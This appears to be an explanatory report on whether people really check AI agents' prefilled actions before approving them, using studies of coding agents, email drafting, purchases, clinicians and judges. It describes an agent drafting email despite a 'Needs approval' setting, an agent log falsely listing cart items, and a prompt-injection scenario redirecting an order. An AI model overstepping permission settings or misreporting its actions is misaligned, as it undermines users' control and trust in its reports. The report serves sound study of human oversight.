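# Prefilled AI actions and the final human click: do people really check them?

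## What is a prefilled action, and what is the final click meant to do?

An AI agent uses software tools to take actions, such as sending mail, editing files or buying things, as well as producing text. Many agents do almost all of a task and leave the last step to a person. A prefilled action is one that an agent has fully prepared and that takes effect once a person approves it. The approval prompt is the screen or message that asks the person to allow or refuse the action. These prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, and found that 15 had users approve individual operations while the agent worked.

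The office manager of a small furniture maker might tell an agent to reorder cabinet hinges. The agent finds the last order, drafts an email asking the supplier for 400 hinges at the old price, attaches a purchase order and stops. The manager sees a recipient, a few lines of text, an icon for the attachment and a Send button. She can still change or delete the draft. Once she clicks Send, the supplier has the order and may start filling it.

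### What people approve

The supplier email is a finished draft. The manager can read everything the recipient will get if she opens the attachment, and she can rewrite a sentence without starting over.

In a staged transaction, the agent has already filled a basket or a payment form, and only a few fields matter, such as the payee, the amount and the items. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, works this way. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Every purchase requires a security check of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved the purchase, but it doesn't show that they read the list of items.

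With coding agents, people mostly approve single commands. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A command is short, but its effect depends on things the approval prompt does not show. Whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder, to use an example from Wang and colleagues, depends on how the project is laid out and how its owner works. They also point out that one request to rework a program's login module can set off dozens of prompts.

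A person may also approve a plan, meaning a list of intended steps, before the agent starts. This plan approval can replace or supplement approval of each step. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a browser-operating agent that uses both. Its users can edit the plan before it runs, and they must approve again before the agent does anything irreversible. For the hinges, the plan might be to find the last order, write to the supplier and attach a purchase order. The manager can read this easily and change it before the agent has done anything. But the plan doesn't include the quantity or the address, so the manager can approve a sound plan and still get a wrong email.

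### What the click is for

The most familiar purpose of the final click is to catch honest mistakes. Suppose the agent misread the last order and wrote 4,000 hinges. A reader who knows how many hinges the workshop uses can easily see the error.

The final click should also stop actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. A message in the supplier thread might contain instructions, invisible to the manager, to send orders and payment details to a new address. The resulting email is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because the attacker has a reason to make it look normal, and may have picked an address one letter off the real one.

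The final click is also meant to let the manager decide whether she wants to send the email, even if every detail is correct. Perhaps she sees the price written out and would now prefer to order half. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for human approval on this purpose. They argue that a request leaves out much of what its author knows and prefers, and that no model, however capable, can supply the missing information. In their view, this makes people "the only available ground-truth oracle" for whether an action fits the user's goals. The argument is convincing about what people want, but it gives no reason to expect that the same person will spot a wrong digit. Wang and colleagues themselves consider current approval mechanisms far from satisfactory.

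Users' idea of a correct result can also change during a task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this happen often when they watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with Magentic-UI. One participant noticed an error in the output and decided that it was acceptable. When a user approves such a result, the click is as much a decision about what is acceptable as a check for errors.

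The click also assigns responsibility. The mail log will show that the manager sent the order at 11:42, and the supplier will treat it as the firm's order (how the law treats it is a separate matter). This is the only purpose of the click that is met even if she didn't read the order, so a firm can have a complete record of human approvals without anyone having checked what they approved.

### When the click is a real check

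The click is a real check only if the reviewer sees what will actually execute, has something independent to compare it with, has the knowledge and time to judge it, and can refuse without much trouble. The supplier email can meet these conditions, but the reviewer has to do more than glance at the draft.

To see what will execute, the manager has to expand the supplier's address and open the attachment, because the draft shows only the supplier's name and an icon labelled "purchase order". The mail program will use the address behind the name, and the supplier will open whatever file is behind the icon. The manager can't rely on the agent's own description of what it has done, because that description can be wrong. In the Magentic-UI study, one participant who was ordering a pizza through the agent added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant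 believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two of them.

To check the draft, the manager has to compare it with an independent source. From the draft alone, she can judge only whether the order is plausible, and 400 and 4,000 are both plausible quantities. She needs the previous order, a stock count, or the supplier's address from the firm's own records. A note from the agent that the quantity matches the last order is not independent evidence, because the misreading that produced the wrong number would produce the same note. Some products supply part of the comparison. For example, an assistant from Braze, a marketing-software company, proposes changes on separate cards that show the old and new values side by side. This makes an unintended change easy to see, but the reviewer still needs another source to know whether the new value is right.

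People can fail to check a prefilled action against the evidence even when the evidence is within reach. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The manager shows this bias if the stock list is open in the next window but she approves 4,000 hinges without looking at it because the email is so well put together. If she has no stock list, she simply lacks the information to check the number. Another cause is habituation, which means paying less attention to a message after seeing it many times. It could dull her response to the Send prompt even if she had no particular faith in the agent.

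Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something close to automation bias. When participants judged a wrong answer to be correct, they often justified this by pointing to the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. Following the steps feels like checking the result, but sensible steps can still lead to a wrong one. The three studies had twelve participants each and mostly used question-answering tasks, so they are poor evidence of how often the mistake would happen with an email or a payment, though they are good evidence of how it comes about.

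The reviewer's knowledge and time are harder to guarantee. A manager who orders hinges every quarter sees at once that 4,000 is absurd, but a temp covering for her may not. Neither will check carefully with thirty drafts to get through before lunch.

Refusing the email is easy if the manager can correct the number and send it, but harder if refusal discards the draft, the agent needs ten minutes to produce another, and the supplier stops taking orders at noon. She then has a reason to hope the draft is fine, which makes it harder for her to check it impartially.

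Some purposes of the click depend on these conditions more than others. The manager needs no outside evidence to confirm that she wants the hinges, because she is checking the order against her own wishes, but she can hardly catch a forged address without it.

### How current products handle approval

The best recent description of commercial practice is Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). From late May to early June 2026, they tested five agents: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's Codex. In a test very close to the supplier case, they gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account, asked them to draft and send email, and repeated the request under each available permission setting.

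Four of the five systems prompted users often, at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest, requiring approval for every action that came under a permission policy. Michael and Roesner found no way to switch this off or to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, was the exception. It had no permission settings for the browser, and the agent went into Gmail without asking, whereas chat mode required approval for the same mailbox.

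The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log listed the step as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Their complaint is about control, because a user who chooses "Needs approval" cannot tell when the agent will wait, and the only stricter setting blocks the tool altogether. The draft itself did little harm, since it was unsent and the researchers had asked for an email.

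Since then the products have changed a lot, mostly towards fewer prompts. In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Now an automatic reviewer, meaning software, usually another AI model, often decides whether a pending action may proceed, instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), such a reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps on those plans. Claude Code still goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and it still stops for any tool that the user has put under an explicit "ask" rule. OpenAI also has an automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*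 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with this reviewer than under manual approval.

OpenAI also released ChatGPT Work, an agent whose cloud version has its own browser, on July 9, after the walkthrough (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on such products, quotes OpenAI's release notes of August 25, in which the company promises confirmation before "consequential actions, such as completing a reservation or payment". If the product works as promised, it narrows the gap that Michael and Roesner found in the remote browser. Foma adds that the release notes do not specify whether the confirmation lists the fields that the agent submits, so a user might still approve a payment without seeing exactly what is being submitted. In September OpenAI launched dots, always-on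 agents whose users define in advance what the agents may do alone (OpenAI, 2026, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*). Dots are also the first agents to use ChatGPT Wallet, where a person still approves every purchase, at least for now. Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give the agents more control eventually.

People are approving fewer routine steps, so a larger share of the remaining clicks involve money or actions they can't undo. A careless click on one of these does more harm than one on a single file edit among fifty.

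### Counting hits and misses

We can compare reviewers, human or automatic, using a few rates. In an invented example, the office manager handles 100 prefilled actions in a month, of which 90 are correct and wanted and 10 are faulty or harmful.

| | Approved as they stood | Refused or corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wanted | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Faulty or harmful | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| All actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |

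Her approval rate, the share of all prompts that she approves, is 95%. Her detection rate, the share of faulty or harmful actions that she stops or corrects, is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Changing 4,000 to 400 before sending the email counts as a detection. Her unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful actions that she approves, is one minus the detection rate, or 70%. A false refusal is the refusal of an action that was both correct and wanted, so turning down an accurate order that she no longer wants does not count. She made two false refusals, about 2% of the 90 good actions.

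The detection rate should be read together with the false refusal rate, because a manager who refused everything would detect every fault but also block every correct order.

An approval log provides only the bottom row of the table. The other rows can be filled in only if someone knows which ten actions were faulty, and in ordinary use often nobody does. Researchers and managers therefore use planted errors, which are known faults they put into prepared actions to see whether the reviewer catches them.

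## How can one tell whether people check what they approve?

In early 2026, users accepted 93% of the permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, Anthropic reported when it announced that an automatic reviewer would become the default. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

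Many users may well click reflexively, but the 97% approval rate, which Anthropic takes as a sign of this, doesn't show it. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out, and a careful reader would approve those too. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that people became more careless either, because Anthropic released new models in between, and users have less to refuse when an agent is more reliable.

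### Who is missing from the approval rate

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people see. Claude Code reads files and searches text without prompting the user, and users can switch off many of the remaining prompts. For example, they can write an allow-rule, which lets every command of a given form run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands.

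Some allow-rules are narrow, such as one that permits a code formatter, while others permit nearly everything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can itself delete files or send data. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. The share of active users with a rule broad enough to let almost anything through would be nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

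Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

All this changes the approval rate in ways that are hard to predict. If users turn off prompts for their safest commands, the remaining prompts are for riskier commands on average, and attentive users should refuse more of them. If an impatient user who approves everything moves to bypass mode, the overall approval rate falls, although nobody has become more careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Those automatically approved actions would not appear in an approval rate, because the user was never asked about them. The 80 cases don't show how risky the setting is, since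 people who report damage are not a fair sample of users.

Asking people how they review requests doesn't establish whether they check them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

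A person can read every request and still approve nearly all of them if nearly all of them are fine. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the careful readers in the 47.7% are mistaken about how carefully they read, though some may be. The two figures are also hard to compare because Salerno and colleagues counted people, while Anthropic counted prompts. A user who clicks through two hundred prompts a day weighs heavily in Anthropic's figure but counts once in a survey.

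### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 1,000 prompts from the same agent. Ten of the actions are bad, and the other 990 are correct and wanted. Ana refuses all ten bad actions and 20 good ones that look odd to her. Ben refuses 30 good actions and none of the bad ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Good actions refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
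| All actions approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% |
| False refusal rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Ana catches errors as well as anyone can and Ben is useless at it, but they have the same approval rate. A colleague who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading any, would have about the same rate and would catch an average of 0.3 of the ten bad actions.

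A short equation shows why. Let *b* be the share of actions that are bad, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false refusal rate and *r* the share of all prompts that the reviewer refuses. Then

*r* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

An approval log gives only the overall refusal rate. Even if we also knew what share of actions were bad, many combinations of bad actions caught and good actions refused would produce the same rate. When 1% of actions are bad, going from catching none of them to catching all of them raises the refusal rate by only one percentage point. A slight change in how often the reviewer refuses good actions is enough to hide that increase.

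The equation does put an upper limit on *d*. A reviewer can't stop more bad actions than the total number refused, so *d* can be at most *r*/*b*. For Ana and Ben this is 3% divided by 1%, which is more than 100% and so rules nothing out. But if 10% of the actions were bad, a reviewer who refused only 3% of prompts could have caught at most 30% of them. The office manager of the hinge orders, who refused or corrected 5 of 100 actions when 10 were faulty, could have caught at most five of the faulty ones, and actually caught three. A high approval rate is therefore strong evidence of poor checking only where errors are known to be common, and for most agents in ordinary use nobody has published how common they are.

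Someone could recheck the refusals afterwards. Among Ana's 30 they would find ten bad actions, which is good evidence that she was reading. Among Ben's 30 they would find none, and they still wouldn't know whether he had been shown any bad actions. To find out, they would have to recheck the 970 actions he approved.

### What the rejected plans show

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they read at least some of them closely enough to dislike them. The 97% approval rate for single commands therefore can't come from a habit of approving whatever appears on the screen.

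But people can reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it. A developer may prefer another software library, want a smaller change, or realise while reading the plan that she asked for the wrong thing. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to continue the conversation with the agent. Personal preference matters much less when a developer is deciding whether to approve a command to run the tests.

Plans are probably also unsuitable far more often than single commands are, which raises *b* and produces more refusals even if users check no more carefully. If half of all plans were unsuitable, a 39% rejection rate would mean that users let through at least 22% of the unsuitable ones. A plan with one dangerous step could easily be among the 61% that users accept. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If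 users also gave a reason, researchers could separate the plans users rejected as faulty from those they simply didn't want.

### Timing the reviewer

Review time is a second measure, and it has the advantage that it can expose an unchecked approval even when the approval was right. Someone who approves a page of text after two seconds hasn't read it.

The largest set of such timings comes from judges. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 search warrant applications that passed through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. More than 3,200 police officers wrote them and nearly 120 judges reviewed them. An officer picks a template, fills in the fields and swears to the facts in an affidavit. The judge on call gets a message, opens the document and decides whether there is probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis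 for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. If the judge approves, the system issues a warrant that is mostly prefilled text. This is close to a prefilled AI action, with a police officer in place of the agent. The system records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides.

Judges approved 93% of applications at first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew before a decision. With those included, the rates are about 90% and 97%, according to a Jotwell review of the study. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took 60 seconds or less. Denials took longer than approvals, with a median of almost seven minutes.

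The 98% is ambiguous in the same way as the 97% for Claude Code. Officers may almost never submit a bad application, or judges may miss the bad ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues think both are partly true, but they had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval. Judges don't get such a measure either. The judge who approves a warrant is usually not the one who hears a later challenge to it, as Thorley explains in Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), so judges rarely learn of their mistakes.

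The Utah data identify individual reviewers, which Anthropic's published totals do not, so the judges can be compared with one another. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80%. If their applications were alike, either the lenient judges approved warrants they should have refused or the strict ones refused warrants they should have granted. But the applications may not have been quite alike. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift.

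#### Is three minutes too short?

The median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds is, by itself, weak evidence of carelessness. The median affidavit has 979 words, so a judge would have to read about 350 words a minute to finish it in that time. The average adult reads nonfiction at 238 words a minute, but a lawyer who knows the form could plausibly read at 350, and the facts of the case usually fill only about half the text. The judges the researchers consulted disagreed about whether three minutes was enough.

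De Figueiredo and colleagues put more weight on whether longer affidavits took longer to review. They should if judges read what they approve, but the correlation between word count and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this suggests judges were "only doing a perfunctory reading".

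There is reason to doubt this, because a few applications that a judge left open for many hours can hide a real relation in a correlation of this kind. The study's medians by type of crime range from 659 words and 1 minute 58 seconds for affidavits about motor vehicle offences to 1,416 words and 3 minutes 49 seconds for those about vice and morals, or about 335 and 370 words a minute. Judges do seem to spend longer on the longer kinds of affidavit, though this doesn't prove that they read any particular one.

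The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time no-knock warrant, which lets police enter a home without announcing themselves. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a phone warrant and issued it with no owner or place named. As written, it allowed police to seize anybody's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The researchers thought this error was probably harmless in practice, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

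#### The judiciary's reply

The Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to correct them. It added that the average in its own data was about 12 minutes per warrant.

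The twelve-minute average and the researchers' three-minute figure can both be right, because the researchers' figure is a median, although KSL NewsRadio described it as an average. If a judge approves nine warrants in 3 minutes each, then opens a tenth, goes to dinner and approves it after 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is 3. A few very long times also raise the average in the real data. The study's own average was almost 23 minutes, or about 9 once the researchers removed 17 applications with recorded times of more than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had already reported the same pattern in state data for one year, with an average of about eight minutes although judges had approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three.

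The complaint about inaccurate data could matter more, but the statement, as KSL NewsRadio quotes it, doesn't identify the inaccuracies. One possible source is the software, which some judges told the researchers occasionally logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it. The other known bias makes the recorded times too long, because the clock counts every minute between opening and decision, including minutes when the judge was doing something else. The complaint doesn't yet give a reason to reject the three-minute median, which the judiciary could easily test by publishing the median from its own data.

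A very short review time can therefore rule out a careful reading, but a long one doesn't prove that the person read carefully. Someone who reads every word of a payment form may still miss a wrong account number.

### Planting errors

A tester can measure detection directly by planting faulty actions and counting how many the reviewer stops. The reviewer must not know which actions were planted, and the tester should also record any correct actions the reviewer rejects.

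The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who spots a command to wipe the whole disk may still miss a payment to an account number with one wrong digit. Approving one must also do no real damage. When Anthropic ran such a test, it changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester clicked.

#### How sure the result is

In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, and 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. With another 1,053 people the figure would have come out slightly different. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated in such a way that, if one repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* planted errors, the usual approximation is

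*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.136 and *n* = 1,053, the standard error is about 0.0106. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.021, so the 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.6%. The result would be poor anywhere in that range, so chance in the choice of testers can't account for it.

Small tests give far less certain results. Suppose that the ten faulty actions in the office manager's month had been planted. She caught three, a measured detection rate of 30%. The formula gives an interval from about 2% to 58%, but the approximation is poor for so few errors, so a statistician would use an exact method, which gives about 7% to 65%. Her employer could conclude little more than that she misses some errors. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many planted errors, because *n* is under a square root in the formula.

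The approval rate becomes more useful once the detection rate is known. Suppose, only for illustration, that the 13.6% detection rate held in ordinary use and that 1% of prompts were dangerous. With a 97% approval rate, users would refuse 300 out of 10,000 prompts. About 14 of those refusals would stop a dangerous action, and the other 286 would be for some other reason. Users would approve the remaining 86 or so dangerous actions.

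#### When the reviewer misses nothing

The usual formula breaks down for a reviewer who catches every planted error, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the reviewer perfect. A different calculation works here. If the reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, and each planted error is an independent trial, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

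(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = −3.0. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*. Any higher miss rate would have produced a perfect score less than one time in twenty.

If a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors, we can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 10% of errors. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 planted errors, all caught. With only ten, the 3/*n* approximation is too rough. The exact bound is 26%, so a reviewer with a perfect score might still miss one real error in four. A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

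These numbers are hard to reach with a single reviewer. If a firm plants one error in every hundred prompts, a reviewer has to go through 30,000 prompts to see 300 planted errors, which takes 300 working days at a hundred prompts a day. The trials also may not be independent, since someone who has just caught a planted error is likely to check the next few prompts more carefully.

Anthropic avoided the second problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command, but this makes its result an average over people. Each tester may have had roughly a one in seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may read everything while the rest read nothing. With one trial per person, both would produce the same 13.6%. In the first case a firm would have to change the task or the screen, but in the second it could give the approvals to the people who read them. To find out which case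 applies, it would have to test the same people several times, far enough apart that they stop expecting a test.

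## How many errors do people catch in work an AI has prepared?

Of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment, 910 approved a clearly dangerous command. In other experiments, physicians, programmers and people supervising everyday errands did better, catching about a third to two thirds of the errors.

### Approving single actions

For a coding study, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

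A refusal rate of 5% is hardly better than no checking. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, and someone who refused that share at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. The comparison is loose because the testers weren't ordinary users, but it suggests that late in a session, the danger of a command had little effect on whether they refused it.

It is less clear how much of the fall from 17% to 5% comes from fatigue or habit. Each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Only testers who got through 50 prompts could be in the late group, and they may have been the fastest to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

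Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made its automatic reviewer the default, and a low human score helps justify that decision (the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands). The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the rate at which testers refused harmless ones, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or how selective the refusals were. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but 13.6% is a poor result unless the commands were very oddly chosen.

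The test environment is a bigger problem for applying the figure to working developers. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and people have little reason to protect an environment they expect to disappear after the study. The 13.6% is therefore best read as a result for people with little at stake, and developers may well be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command had nothing to do with the agent's task, which should have made it stand out.

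People did much better in an experiment closer to the work of an office manager. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They approved about 73% of all the actions, far below the 97% for Claude Code, but more than a third of the actions in this experiment should have been refused.

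The detection rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions: buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, accessing bank transactions, and accessing private messages. Some approvals were probably deliberate. A traveller might welcome the call to the airport even if they hadn't asked for it, and excluding that action raises the detection rate to 68%.

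Yan's participants also had an easy comparison. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so they only had to remember what the user had asked for. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt. That may be enough to notice a lounge pass the user hadn't requested, but the experiment didn't test whether they would notice a wrong digit in a payment they did want to make. Mistakes also had no real consequences for them, because the assistant had no access to real accounts.

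### Sending a drafted reply

Many doctors now get AI-drafted replies to messages patients send through a clinic's website. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physician had removed each error before "sending" the reply.

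One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave a stomach bug as the cause of a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five caught the missed ketoacidosis and that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

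Those last figures show that editing a draft doesn't guarantee that someone has checked it. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but at most nine sent that draft unchanged, so at least four edited it and left the error in. A log that counted every edited draft as carefully reviewed would have included these drafts.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, though all but one had sent at least one error to a fictitious patient during the task.

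Twenty physicians and four errors are too few to estimate precisely how often doctors in general catch errors. The published accounts also describe no comparison group that answered the same messages without drafts, and a busy physician writing her own reply might overlook ketoacidosis too. The experiment therefore measures how well physicians correct faulty drafts, but not how many more errors reach patients because of the drafts.

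#### What clinicians do with real drafts

In real clinics, staff ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several of tools in live use. Clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts in one health system and 20% on average in another. In a third they used 17.5%, and 35.8% later, after nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts unedited or with minimal edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same low use and nearly universal editing in live pilots.

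This looks like the opposite of what happened in the simulation, but there the researchers asked the 20 physicians to review and edit every draft. A clinician at work can skip the draft and write a reply from scratch, which is often quicker when the draft is bad. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that errors in the drafts can slow doctors down. A Claude Code user has no such easy alternative when a prompt appears, because the agent waits for an answer.

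We also can't infer from low use how many errors clinicians catch, because many of the drafts they passed over may have contained none. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy. We would need to know whether they pass over faulty drafts more often than sound ones.

There is some evidence that people check work an AI has prepared. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded, so clinicians tended to start from the better drafts. The drafts they used still contained 36 errors in total, and the counts don't show how many of those the clinicians removed before sending.

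A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. One was a failure to direct the patient to more urgent care, the same kind of error that most of the 20 physicians missed in the simulation. But the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, and could easily be chance.

The live evidence shows that clinicians don't send whatever the software offers, which is a good reason not to assume that two thirds of faulty drafts reach patients. But it doesn't show how well clinicians check the drafts they decide to use, which is what the simulation measured.

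### Accepting finished code

A coding agent's work can pass every available test and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills handled such work. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its solution straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they submitted a task, their code had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

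The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. Two others contained a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. The remaining two contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Two participants had incomplete results for their last task, and one of those was a silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect attempts to analyse. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

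The share of participants who fixed the defect varied widely between tasks. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In a task about merging overlapping class times, the code also merged classes that ran back to back, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". One of 12 participants fixed that. The 39% is an average over six particular silent defects, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for another six.

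#### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But many of these checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In 23 attempts they were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 40 attempts participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect.

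For the billing task, such evidence might be the output for a member with one charge and an equal refund. The balance should be zero, but the faulty code would show the full charge. Testing a cancelled charge instead would be sensible, but it wouldn't reveal the refund error.

Seeing evidence of a defect didn't always lead participants to fix it. In five of the 35 attempts, they saw the revealing output but didn't recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 attempts succeeded, and participants found the other two defects without a targeted test.

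Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar gap between noticing and correcting errors when participants asked a web agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Refusing an action is easier than correcting it, since a reviewer can stop a wrong payment without knowing the correct amount.

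#### Confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were nearly as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, but their confidence in the second round was about the same.

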